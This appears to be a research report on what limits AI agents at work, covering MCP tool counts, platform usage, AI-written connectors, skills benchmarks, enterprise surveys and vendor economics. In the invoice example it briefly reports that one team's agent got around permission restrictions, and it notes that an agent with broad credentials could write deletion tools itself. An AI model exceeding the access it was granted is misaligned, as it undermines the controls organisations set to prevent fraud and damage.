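AI platforms can observe requests directly, without relying on downloads. Stein compiled results from several studies of such platforms and converted them to the same occupational categories. Three of the platforms offer agents that can act: OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models; Anthropic's API for Claude; and Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity.

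| Record | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public MCP tools | 92.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, May to November 2025 | 58.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude API usage, November 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| Comet queries, July to October 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Programming is the largest use in all four records, but its share on every platform is far below the 92% that downloads suggest. The download figure is probably higher because most people who install servers from npm and PyPI are programmers. An office worker who clicks on a connector in Claude isn't counted in those downloads. Smithery's records, which include some remote servers, fall in between, with IT tools making up about 80% of uses.

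The platforms are too different to compare exactly. OpenRouter measures usage by the amount of text processed, so one long programming session can count for more than hundreds of short questions. Tool calls accounted for only about 15% of its text by late 2025, so many of its users may not have been running agents. Comet's users chose a browser, so they did more of the tasks people usually do in browsers.

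Computer and mathematical jobs make up only 1.8% of the world's workforce, so even on Comet, agents did far more of this work than its share of jobs would suggest. That could be because programmers' systems are the easiest to reach, because models are especially good at code, or because programmers try new software first. Usage shares can't separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to know which requests users gave up on, and whether they did so because of a missing connection or a poor result.

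The records are also a better measure of popularity than of importance. An agent that files a company's tax return may add one task a year, while a coding agent may add thousands. If filing the return saves a week of work, the tax agent's share of requests will greatly understate its value.

### From a published tool to a completed task

Each of these measures is a different distance from the question of what agents can do. From furthest to closest:

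| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Somebody wrote the tool and made it public | Private tools, and whether the server works |
| Installed | Somebody put the tool where an agent could use it | Remote servers, repeat downloads, and whether an agent ever called the tool |
| Called | An agent tried to use the tool | Whether the call worked and helped with the task |
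| Task completed | The agent did what the user wanted | Whether it could have done so without the tool |

Suppose an insurance company builds an MCP server that lets agents read and update its claims, and three thousand employees use it every day. Counts of published tools don't include the server, and its installation appears, if at all, as a few downloads of a developer kit. The AI provider may see the calls but probably can't tell whether the claims were settled correctly. Only the insurer can know that, and it has little reason to share the information.

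For those employees, this one server could matter more than all the public tools that Tang and colleagues counted. Soria Parra has said that most MCP servers are private. PolicyLayer, Nordic APIs and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* all acknowledge that they can't include such servers. Public counts are therefore weakest where most office work happens. They also can't show whether private tools are growing faster than public ones.

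Workato, which sells software for linking business systems, gave about 1,000 employees access to Claude, and they used it for 150 to 200 chats a day. By the company's account, reported by Nordic APIs, this rose to around 1,000 a day after Workato added MCP servers that could read private company information but not change it. The account doesn't mention a new model that might explain the five- to sevenfold increase, but there was no comparison group, and employees may have been getting used to Claude anyway. Workato also has an interest in showing that connections matter, and the number of chats doesn't measure how many tasks were completed.

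An AI provider could run a much better test with records it already has. When a large service opens an official server, some customers connect it immediately and others wait for months. The provider could compare how often the same model completed the same kinds of task for each group before and after the server opened. Customers who connect early are probably more enthusiastic users, but the figures from before the opening would help correct for that. If completion rose only among the connected customers, the provider could attribute the increase to the new interface. If it rose equally in both groups, agents without the connection were probably using the service through a browser, or the tasks had never depended on it.

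## Studies of connectors written by AI

Developers increasingly use AI to write the tools that agents use. If better models are one reason tools have multiplied, the growth in tools isn't a fully separate cause of progress in agents. How much this matters depends on how many connectors AI writes and what obstacles agents still face once the code is written.

### Signs of AI help in new servers

Stein searched the public MCP servers in the AI Security Institute's study for traces of AI coding tools. Of the servers created in January 2025, 6% showed such traces within their first month. By February 2026, that share had risen to 62%. Over the whole period, 28% of servers showed traces of AI coding tools. These servers contained 36% of all tools, with about 12 each compared with 8 for the rest.

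Any one of four signals was enough to count a server as AI-assisted:

- a "Co-Authored-By" line naming an AI tool in a saved code change or a proposal to merge one, which coding agents add automatically
- a settings file for an AI tool, such as `CLAUDE.md`
- a change or proposal from a known AI bot's account
- a mention of an AI tool in the text that accompanies a change or proposal

These signals miss a lot of AI help. A developer who copies code from a chat window leaves none of them, and some ways of merging changes hide the co-author lines. The last signal can also produce false positives, since "cursor" is both a coding tool and an ordinary word. A server with one labelled change counts the same as a server that AI wrote entirely, so 62% is the share of new servers with some detected AI help, not the share of code that AI wrote.

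The rise may be exaggerated. If developers moved from chat windows to coding agents that sign their code, the detected share would have grown even with no change in how much code AI wrote.

Stein also ran the READMEs of 197 projects through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 85 projects, and Stein's signals flagged 24 of those and 31 others. Two unrelated labels would have overlapped on about 24 projects by chance, so the check gives almost no information about how much AI-written code the signals miss.

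### AI-written code and security flaws

Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, examined 19,077 MCP projects in *Hunt Them All* and found AI bot activity in 8.3% of them. They then searched the code for habits they associate with AI, such as emoji, decorative boxes and large numbers of error-handling blocks, and estimated that at least 20% of projects contained AI-written code. None of these habits is conclusive. For example, half of the projects had unused imports, which human programmers also leave behind.

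The researchers also used AI agents to look for security flaws, and most of the reported flaws didn't survive review:

| Stage | Possible flaws |
|---|---|
| First scan by a Gemini agent | 17,558 |
| Left after the same model reviewed them | just over 15,000 |
| Random sample of those | 2,287 |
| Flagged by a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 438 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 93 |

Only about 4% of the sampled reports were confirmed. The most common confirmed flaw was SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. Many of the rejected reports did not account for context. For example, some warned that an attacker could write to a database that the server already let its users change.

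This 4% rate applies to possible flaws, not projects, so multiplying it by the 15,000 possible flaws gives an estimate of about 610 exploitable ones. Oliveira and Fiser instead multiply it by 19,000 projects and estimate about 770. The true number could be higher than 610 because the Claude agent may have dismissed some real flaws.

The paper also reports signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the projects with confirmed flaws, compared with at least 20% of all projects, and treats the difference as disproportionate. This is weak evidence that AI made the code less safe, because the 20% figure is a minimum and large projects have more room for both signs of AI and flaws. The records of bot activity point the other way, with bots active in 3% of the vulnerable projects and 8.3% of all projects, but that 3% is only two of 68 projects. The flaws still matter for the supply of tools, because a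 company's agents can't use a connector that its security team rejects.

### Servers generated from API specifications

Much of the work of writing a connector is translating an existing web API. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) studied 114 official servers and found that 89% relied wholly or partly on a web API the company already had. Of those that relied on it wholly, 92% did little more than pass requests to it.

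Researchers built AutoMCP to see how much of the work of writing connectors a program could do. It reads an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable list of an API's operations, inputs and login methods, and writes one tool for each operation. The basic version uses no language model. The researchers ran it on 77 APIs and tested 2,190 of the resulting tools, of which 1,666 (76%) worked.

The failures tended to affect a whole API at once. All 81 GitHub tools and all 151 tools for the payment company Stripe failed in testing because the specifications left out the login method or described it wrongly. Other specifications gave an incomplete web address or omitted a required header, a line of information that the service expects with each request.

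A second program, SpecFix, compared each specification with the company's documentation and asked GPT-4.1 to correct the mismatches. This raised the success rate to 94.2%, and all the tested GitHub and Stripe tools then worked. Sixteen of the 19 corrections were right. In two of the other three, the documentation didn't contain the correct web address, so the model filled in a placeholder. The repairs also broke 10 tools that had worked.

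An ordinary program therefore accounted for most of the result, and the language model added 18 percentage points. This weakens the idea that developers needed better models to build connectors. Where a company had published an accurate specification, they could have generated a server automatically as soon as MCP existed, but only 4.6% of the tools on the pass-through servers used code generated from a specification.

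The 94.2% figure measures whether the tools work, not whether an agent would use them well, because the testers told Claude which tool to call and gave it valid inputs. AutoMCP also produced 1,114 tools for GitHub, far too many for a model to choose from easily. Filtering and merging reduced the total for all 77 APIs from 8,890 to 6,768. Human developers are much more selective, and the median official server covers 19% of its API's operations.

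### Servers generated from code libraries

In *Code2MCP*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried the harder job of turning 50 scientific and engineering code projects into MCP servers. Several agents, all running GPT-4o, divide the work of installing each project, choosing which functions to offer, and writing the server and its tests. When a test fails, one agent diagnoses the problem and another rewrites the faulty part.

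A conversion counted as a success only if the server started and at least three documented functions worked. Twenty-four projects passed the basic tests at first, and the repair loop raised the number of successful conversions to 32 of 50 (64%). In 12 of the 18 failures, the agents failed to rebuild the project's software environment. Some other projects were collections of scripts or interactive programs that were hard to reduce to separate functions.

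On a smaller set of projects, the researchers compared the system with ten graduate students who wrote the servers by hand. Success rates were similar in most fields, but the system took tens of minutes while the students took hours. The version of GPT-4o is from May 2024, so current models would probably do considerably better.

These servers add more variety than another Gmail connector would, because they cover specialist software such as protein models and fluid simulations. But an agent with a command line could install the same software and call it directly. A ready-made server would mainly save that agent from repeating the set-up for every task.

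### Tools that agents make during a task

An agent can also make a tool partway through a job. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Ren, Chen and colleagues treat tools, prompts and memory as parts of the agent that it can change itself. For example, it can refine an existing tool or create a new one. Such changes are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the model's weights.

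An agent with the necessary permission must also be competent enough to write the code it needs. The MCP agent on ServiceNow wrote the script it needed, but DeepSeek-V3.1 never wrote the commands to update the Hugging Face pages.

### Skills written by people and by models

Models can also write skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 automatically graded tasks. For each task, human contributors supplied curated skills that contained general expertise but not the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

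For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those. The last column is worked out from the reported differences:

| Harness and model | No skills | Curated skills | Agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

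The agents performed worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes writing it took effort away from the task. Other skills contained errors presented as fact. Only this last problem concerns what the model knows, so a better harness might recover some of the lost performance.

The best curated skills contained details that an agent couldn't easily infer, such as sensible default settings or the quirks of a data source. On one network intrusion detection task, skills raised success from zero to 81.5%. Longer instructions weren't better, and the most exhaustive skills raised success by only 0.7 points. The average gain is probably larger than most users would get, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions.

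The result for self-written skills has changed between versions of SkillsBench. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier run in which these skills lowered success by only 1.3 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can build a library of skills for tasks it hasn't seen yet.

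More recently, an automated method overtook the curated skills. *Skill∞* (2026) starts with a generic skill and optimises it for the task:

| Skills used on SkillsBench | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Optimised by Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent without optimisation | 42.9% |

The comparison slightly favours Skill∞, because its skills are specific to each task while the curated ones cover a class of problems. Even so, despite the earlier results, models seem able to write useful skills if they have a way to improve the first draft.

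### One cause behind two trends

Suppose a company releases a better coding model. Developers use it to write more connectors, and agents running on it also do more with every connector they have. The new model contributes to the increase in both tools and completed tasks, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show that the tools caused the improvement. Economists call this problem endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain, or on something else that affects both.

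Two equations give a rough picture, with A for access and C for competence as before:

```
new tools per month = h + w × C
completed share     = A × C
```

Here h is the number of tools that people would make without help from AI, and w measures how many more they make as models become more competent. New tools increase A only if they give agents access to a system they couldn't reach before. For simplicity, the sketch treats writing connectors and using them as one ability.

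Stein's figures don't show w, the share of AI-assisted servers that developers wouldn't have written without AI. If developers would have written all of them by hand anyway, w is zero. If they would have written none, AI was responsible for at least 62% of the new servers in February 2026, assuming the detected signs of AI use were genuine. The true value of w is probably somewhere in between, and the number of public skills suggests that it is well above zero. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in the spring of 2026, with 33,692 added on the busiest day. It is hard to believe that people wrote most of these by hand, though the study didn't measure AI authorship.

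If better models raise competence by 20% in a year, and connectors written with those models raise access by 20%, the share of tasks completed grows by 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). A forecaster who compares completed tasks with model releases might attribute the whole 44% to a "model trend". Adding a separate "tool trend" of 20% would then count the new connectors twice and raise the forecast to 73% (1.44 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

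A forecaster can avoid this by measuring the model trend with a fixed set of tools, as the rescored MCP-Atlas results do. Combining 20% for models with 20% for tools then gives the correct 44%. But the two trends still aren't independent. If models stopped improving, w × C would stop growing too, so developers would no longer make tools at an increasing rate.

To estimate w, researchers would need a change in coding ability unrelated to the demand for tools. For example, if an AI company withdrew its coding model from one country, researchers could compare how many new connectors developers released there and in similar countries, before and after the withdrawal.

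### Why public tools could become fewer

Better models could also reduce the number of public tools. Stein notes that although AI makes tools easier to create, agents able to write reliable tools for each task would have less need for public ones. An agent might write a script for a company's accounting system, use it once and delete it. The agent could do more while the number of public tools stayed the same or fell.

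Which effect is larger probably depends on how often people need the same tool. If an agent takes 20 minutes to write and test a connector that thousands of people use daily, sharing it saves a lot of work. For a one-off job with an obscure database, publishing the code might take more work than it saves. A capable agent may not need a separate connector if it can send requests directly to an API, as the agents with one generic tool did on ServiceNow.

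The slower growth of the older marketplaces fits this prediction, but it could also occur if the market already had enough email connectors. Companies that run APIs could help distinguish between these explanations, because if agents were replacing public tools with their own code, their direct requests to the API should rise as calls through public connectors level off.

### What a model can write and what it can't grant

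A model can write a server, correct a specification or draft a skill, but it can't give itself an account. AutoMCP's finished servers come with a settings file where a person must enter passwords or access tokens. Mastouri and colleagues also left out operations that needed a paid subscription, credentials restricted to certain countries or an account they couldn't get. The 94.2% success rate therefore applies to systems the researchers already had permission to use.

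Official servers rarely offer tools for deleting data or managing users, but the underlying API often supports both. An agent whose credential permits these actions could write the missing tools itself, which is another reason for owners to limit what the credential allows.

Some systems have no suitable API. Mastouri and colleagues found that only 165 of the 279 working projects in Anthropic's catalogue of official servers came from companies with a conventional, publicly documented web API. Some of the others use different interfaces, such as direct database connections. A model can write code for an existing API, but the service's owner decides whether to provide one.

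## Surveys and interviews with organisations that deploy agents

People who run agents inside a company can see which jobs fail and often why, information that benchmarks and counts of available tools can't provide. Researchers, AI companies and statistical offices have asked them what holds agents back. Problems with integration and data come up in nearly every survey, but their rank varies with the wording of the question and the interests of whoever asks it.

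### The builders of working agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed answers in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. They recruited the survey respondents mainly through professional networks and events at Berkeley. Their main results cover 86 systems in production or being piloted.

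Respondents could skip any question, so most results cover only some of the systems. Sixty answered a question about how many steps or cycles their system can run autonomously before it needs user input. The answer was ten or fewer for 68% of these systems, and four or fewer for 47%. Research and prototype systems tended to allow more steps. In the interviews, teams attributed their limits to complex problems, unpredictable agent plans and the need to avoid delays, rather than to missing tools.

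But a step limit affects which tools are useful. If moving a meeting takes 3 calls through a connector or 30 clicks in a browser, and each click counts as a step, a team that limits its agent to ten steps can hand over the whole job only through the connector. The limits have probably loosened since 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. But Pan and colleagues expect some teams to keep people involved by choice, however good the models become.

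Only 29 respondents ranked the challenges, sorting five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Eleven (37.9%) put core technical performance first, a category that covers reliability, scale, speed and computing resources. Five put compliance and user trust first, one put governance first, and the other 12 chose either data and model integrity or system integration and validation. Reliability's lead therefore depends partly on how the researchers drew the categories, and 29 people are too few to settle the order.

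The interviews are more informative about access. In five of the 20 cases, the agent was hard to fit into old systems with their own security and compliance rules, which limited what it could do or where the team could use it. These agents did different kinds of work, including human resources, software development and diagnosing website failures.

The study probably understates such obstacles. If a company abandoned its agent because it couldn't get a login for the main database, that agent isn't among the 86 systems.

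### Paying a supplier's invoice

Suppose a supplier emails a factory a $12,000 invoice for 1,200 valves at $10 each. Before paying, an agent has to check that the factory ordered the valves and that they arrived. The purchasing system shows an order for 100 boxes of 12. The delivery record, in a 20-year-old warehouse program with no usable API, shows "95 received". The supplier's bank details are in the accounting system, which also makes the payment.

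The right amount is $11,400, because five boxes are missing. An agent that can't open the warehouse program might trust the invoice and pay $600 too much. An agent that can open it but takes "95" to mean single valves would pay only $950. The first mistake comes from a lack of access and the second from a lack of competence, although a clearly labelled field would have prevented the second.

The factory also sets permissions for each person. The clerk who starts the agent can see invoices and payments, but not orders or deliveries. If the agent has only the clerk's permissions, it can't compare the three records. If it also has the buyer's and the warehouse manager's, a single agent can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay for them. The factory separated those permissions to prevent the fraud that this combination allows. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave its agent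 the same permissions as the person using it. The team still had trouble, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Finally, the accounting system has no test copy, so every trial payment would move real money. Six of the interviewed teams dealt with risks like this by giving their agents read-only access, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. The factory would probably have the agent prepare each payment and a clerk approve it.

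| Obstacle | What a connector changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records in several systems | The agent can read each system that has a connector | Someone must authorize each one |
| Old program with no API | Nothing, until someone builds an interface to it | The agent must use the screen, or a person must look up the delivery |
| Permissions set per person | The agent can use the clerk's permissions | The clerk's permissions don't cover the whole job |
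| Inconsistent fields | The agent gets the number 95 | The agent must work out that it means boxes |
| No test environment | The agent may gain the power to pay | Nobody can safely test how it uses that power |

A better model could operate the warehouse program through its screen, and it would be more likely to notice that 95 valves is an odd delivery for an order of 1,200. But it couldn't decide who may see purchase orders, and the factory would still have to pay for a test system. The software's owner may also restrict outside agents in its contract terms, as SAP and Slack have done.

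### How the obstacles rank

The factory's warehouse manager might call the $600 overpayment an integration problem, the finance director a reliability problem and the head of IT a data problem. Survey categories overlap in the same way, so small differences in how often respondents choose each one mean little.

In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, asked business leaders in 2026 what was keeping them from running their operations with agents. In April 2026, the consultancy McKinsey published a ranking of such obstacles in a chart titled *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI, % of respondents*.

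Data features more prominently in two other surveys. IT Brief UK reports one in which respondents chose the top three barriers that kept their agents from reaching production. PYMNTS (2026) describes an April survey of executives, who could name as many organisational barriers to AI performance as they liked and typically named four or five.

| Survey | Share of respondents naming each obstacle |
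|---|---|
| Anthropic | Integration 46%, cost 43%, data access and quality 42%, change management 39% |
| McKinsey | Talent 31%, integration 29%, security, reliability or hallucinations 26%, regulation 24%, data foundations 21% |
| Deloitte | No unified, accessible data 72%, unable to trust and govern agents 70%, integration too costly and complex 67% |
| IT Brief UK | Data quality and trust 75.9%, missing context 63.5%, security 61.7%, skills 25.9%, immature tooling 19.5% |
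| PYMNTS | Data quality 63%, budget 49%, governance 48%, lack of trust in models 17% |

Integration comes first in one of these rankings, a close second in another and third in another. The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because respondents who can choose any number of answers will choose more than those limited to three. The wording of the question can also change the order within a single survey. In the PYMNTS survey, integration wasn't among the three barriers that executives named most often, but it came first, with only 19%, when the same executives had to choose their single biggest barrier.

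These results give little information about model reliability. McKinsey's chart combines it with security, and Anthropic, which sells the models and has little reason to advertise their mistakes, leaves it out of its discussion of barriers. Still, only 17% of the executives in the PYMNTS survey reported a lack of trust in models, which suggests that by 2026 many managers saw their own systems and data as the larger problem.

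### Data quality and trust ahead of tools

In the survey in IT Brief UK, respondents named data quality and trust (in the company's data, not the model) almost four times as often as immature tooling. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that agents mostly need more connections. The survey's context category includes data definitions, relationships between records and the policies that apply to them. In the factory, the missing context is the rule that the warehouse counts boxes.

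A connector can deliver bad data faster, and an agent that can act on that data may do more damage than one that can only read it. However, instructions could provide some of the missing context. If the owner of the purchasing system supplied a skill that explained its units, an agent could avoid the mistake without a better model, but only the factory knows how its own staff fill in the fields.

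Another contrary result comes from Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), in which only 5% of 95 engineering leaders with AI in production named accurate tool calling as a top challenge. Cleanlab, which sells software for making AI more reliable, interprets the low figure as a sign that companies aren't yet attempting difficult work. The figure also doesn't capture problems caused by missing integrations, because the question concerns how well agents use the tools they have.

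Cleanlab also found that 70% of regulated companies rebuilt their agent software at least every three months. For these companies, a common protocol could be more useful than any single connector, because they could keep the same servers when they replaced the harness.

### Surveys by companies that sell integration

Several of the surveys most favourable to the integration argument come from companies that sell integration. One is Salesforce, which owns MuleSoft, whose software connects business systems. In its *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, 96% of IT leaders agreed that the success of agents depends on integration across systems, a statement few were likely to dispute. A more useful result from the same survey, reported by CIO Dive, is that 35% called disconnected apps and data a primary hurdle.

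Jitterbit, another integration company, surveyed businesses about automating whole processes. Its report describes integration as one of two things critical to success. Among the businesses still working towards full automation, about four in ten named security as a challenge, and fewer than 15% named budget. The figure for budget was much higher in the PYMNTS survey, at 49%, so Jitterbit's respondents or its choice of questions must have been unusual.

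Paragon's *The 2026 State of agentic Integrations Report* (2026) surveyed 600 leaders at firms that sell software to businesses. Paragon says that 81% of these firms had released or were building agents that act through integrations, up from 25% a year earlier, and that agents break in the underlying infrastructure. The respondents probably know this problem well, since their customers expect agents to work with many other companies' software. But Paragon sells a product to address it, and a sample of software firms is weak evidence about hospitals or factories.

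CrewAI, which sells a platform for building agents, asked what companies look for when they choose one. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 34% put security and governance first, 30% chose ease of integration and 24% chose reliability and performance. These answers describe buyers' priorities, and a company might rank integration highly because it had already solved that problem once and didn't want to do it again.

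### Firms that haven't reached the problem

Statistical offices survey far more businesses and don't sell software, but they mostly ask about AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey, from roughly 10% of the businesses approached. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions.

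Many businesses with no plans to use AI don't think it applies to them. In North Carolina, about 63% of these businesses gave this reason, according to the Independent Tribune. Lack of knowledge and concerns about privacy or security were the next most common reasons.

The survey in *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), had a similar result. Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that carried out the work, reports that 16% of businesses used AI. Only 7% of those used agents, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), which works out at about 1% of all businesses. The most common barrier was the lack of an identified need, at 71%. A more recent survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in June 2026, found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, the most widely used type of AI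 in the survey. The ONS describes the effect on most adopters as limited so far.

Incompatibility with existing equipment, software or systems kept 6.38% of businesses with 50 to 249 employees from using AI, according to 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported by Euronews (2026). Lack of expertise kept 10.51% from using it, and cost kept 5.67%.

Those shares look small because they include every business of that size. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, uses Eurostat's figures for firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but weren't using it. Of these, 70.31% cited a lack of expertise, 53.61% cited legal uncertainty, and only 17.79% thought AI wouldn't be useful. Firms that have considered AI therefore seem to face practical obstacles. Most firms that haven't considered it seem to see no reason to, so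 a new connector would make no difference to them yet.

### Connectors that stay switched off

AI companies can also check what their customers do. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) reported that roughly one in four enterprises had not turned on the connectors that give its models access to company data. These firms already had connectors available and were paying for the model, so the missing step was turning the connectors on, rather than getting more tools or a better model. OpenAI concluded that the main constraint was now organisational readiness rather than model performance or tooling. However, it offered no ranking of obstacles to support this, and it sells both the models and the tools.

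Employees don't necessarily use a connector just because their organisation has turned it on. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives 2026 figures for plugins, which by then meant packages that can combine skills with connections to company data and software. All of the firms could use the same models, but 9% of weekly users at typical firms used a plugin, compared with 21% at what OpenAI calls frontier firms (the 10% with the heaviest use of AI) and 95% at OpenAI itself.

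This is weaker evidence than it appears that tools explain the difference between firms, because OpenAI defines frontier firms by the amount of text its models generate per user. Agents with tools generate a lot of text, so using plugins helps to put a firm in the frontier group. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports only that the widening gap appears alongside greater use of such connections, and enthusiastic staff could account for both.

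Heavier use may not mean more output either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in US Census data, firms using AI more broadly tend to perform better commercially. Successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't show that connections raise output.

Surveys can't measure how much a new integration would help an agent, because respondents report the obstacles they notice, and they notice the first one that stops them. Suppose a factory's agent fails on 40 of every 100 invoices because it can't open the warehouse program. The factory's owner would reasonably name integration as the main obstacle. But if 30 of those 40 invoices also had confusing units that the agent would misread, connecting it to the warehouse program would let it finish only 10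 more. The owner wouldn't learn about the units problem until the connection was working.

### One sign-in for every connector

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have announced a new method intended to remove the need for each employee to approve connections. Under the protocol's ordinary rules, even after an administrator allows a connector, every employee has to sign in to the service and approve the connection. The MCP announcement says this effort keeps most of the available data and tools switched off. The ordinary process also leaves security teams with no central record of who has connected what, and an employee can attach a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

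Enterprise-managed authorization, which Soria Parra and Delimarsky date to June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees already sign in to their work software. It works in four steps:

1. An administrator chooses which groups of employees may use which MCP servers.
2. An employee signs in to the AI application in the usual way.
3. The application obtains a signed grant from the identity provider, which confirms who the employee is and that company policy allows the connection.
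4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token from the server's own authorization system, without showing the employee a consent screen.

Without central approval, a company with 2,000 employees and seven connectors would need up to 14,000 separate approvals. Central approval could have an even larger effect on work that spans several systems. If each employee has a 60% chance of having approved any given connector, independently of the others, only about 13% will have all four that a meeting briefing might need, whereas central approval gives all four to everyone in the right group.

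In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, a customer describes using central authorization to give 2,000 employees their connectors. Previously, each new employee had to work through a queue of approvals. Supabase says that customers who wanted to use it through Claude used to need either an organisation owner's account or personal access tokens for everyone on the team. These are endorsements on a product page, and none measures how many more tasks people completed.

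At launch, the method worked with one identity provider, Okta, and with connectors from seven companies, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined later. In September 2026, *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) described how to use the method with Keycloak, an open-source alternative to Okta.

At the factory, the clerk would no longer have to approve the email, purchasing and accounting connectors one by one, provided that all three supported the new method. The clerk still couldn't see purchase orders, because the method only passes on permissions that people already have. The warehouse program would remain inaccessible. The administrator could also quickly cut off a connector for everyone in a group by removing the group's permission in the identity provider.

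## Why software companies open their services to agents

The most useful connector for business software usually comes from the company that sells the product, and official servers like these get most of the downloads. Running one lets another company's AI do work that customers used to do in the seller's own interface, which may reduce the seller's number of paying users. Many companies have decided that offering one is worth this risk, while others, including SAP, restrict outside agents by contract.

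### What a vendor can gain or lose

One reason software companies open their services to agents is to find new customers. Someone searching Claude's connector directory or ChatGPT's app directory for a way to send invoices may find a company they had never heard of. A connector may also keep existing customers from leaving, since a sales team that plans its week in ChatGPT has less use for a customer database that ChatGPT can't read. HubSpot, which sells a customer database, lists "integration with third-party applications and data sources" among the factors it competes on, in a filing reproduced on Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. This is only mild evidence, because the list also includes ease of use and several other factors any software company would mention.

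Agents may also use a vendor's service even if the vendor hasn't opened it to them, since they can now work through web pages about as well as through an API. An API lets the vendor more easily see which application is calling, limit how often it calls and charge for the traffic.

The risks depend on how the vendor makes money. Online shops often want agents to read their pages, because a recommendation from ChatGPT can bring a sale. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) contrasts them with ad-funded sites, which can lose revenue even to an agent that follows all their rules. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that each publisher declare whether agents must pay to read its pages. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) expects agents to make tiny payments directly to content producers, but acknowledges the worry that advertising income could collapse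 before such payments become common.

A vendor that charges per user may sell fewer seats (paid user accounts) when a customer's agents do the work. Opening its service to outside agents may also help a competitor, since some vendors sell their own agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and Atlassian's Rovo. Figma has a connector for Claude, but The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* lists it among the companies offering discounts on their own AI products.

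Vendors that restrict agents rarely give competition as the reason. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that fraud, privacy and server load can justify limits, but adds that a blanket ban on agents that users have authorised may also protect the vendor from another company coming between it and its customers. Outsiders can't observe a vendor's motive, but they can check whether it lets its own agent do things it forbids outside agents to do. If both agents would make the same number of requests, server load is a weak reason for treating them differently.

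### A break-even fee for agent access

The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor charges $50 a month per seat, and one of its customers has 100 seats. If the vendor opens its service to agents, they will do enough of the work for the customer to cancel 20 seats. The agents will make 200,000 calls a month, each costing the vendor a tenth of a cent to serve.

The vendor loses $1,000 a month in seats and spends $200 on serving calls. To be no worse off, it must collect $1,200 from the calls, or 0.6 cents each:

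```
break-even fee = serving cost per call + (seats × share lost × seat price) / calls
               = $0.001 + (100 × 0.20 × $50) / 200,000
               = $0.006
```

This assumes that the customer would keep all 100 seats if the vendor refused to open. The answer changes a lot under other assumptions:

| If the vendor refuses | Break-even fee per call |
|---|---|
| The customer keeps all 100 seats | 0.6 cents |
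| There is a 10% chance that the customer leaves | 0.35 cents |
| There is a 24% chance that the customer leaves | nothing |
| Agents use the screen instead, and the customer cancels 20 seats anyway | 0.1 cents or less |

As agents get better at using computers, vendors therefore have less reason to refuse them access. If agents can do the job through the screen, a vendor loses paid seats whether or not it opens its service to them, so it is better off opening the service and charging any fee above the cost of serving a call.

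New customers can also make free access worthwhile. With no fee, each customer brings in $3,800 a month after serving costs instead of $5,000. To make up the difference, the vendor would need about 32 new customers of the same size for every 100 it already has. That is a lot to expect from a directory listing, so fear of losing customers is probably the stronger motive for an established company. A start-up with ten customers would need only four new ones.

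A fee per call is risky for both sides because nobody knows how many calls an agent will make. If a better agent did the same work in 50,000 calls, the break-even fee would rise to 2.1 cents. If a careless one made 600,000 calls at 0.6 cents each, the customer's bill would rise from $5,000 to $7,600, despite the cancelled seats. Charging for each finished job avoids this risk, but the vendor and the customer have to agree on what counts as finished.

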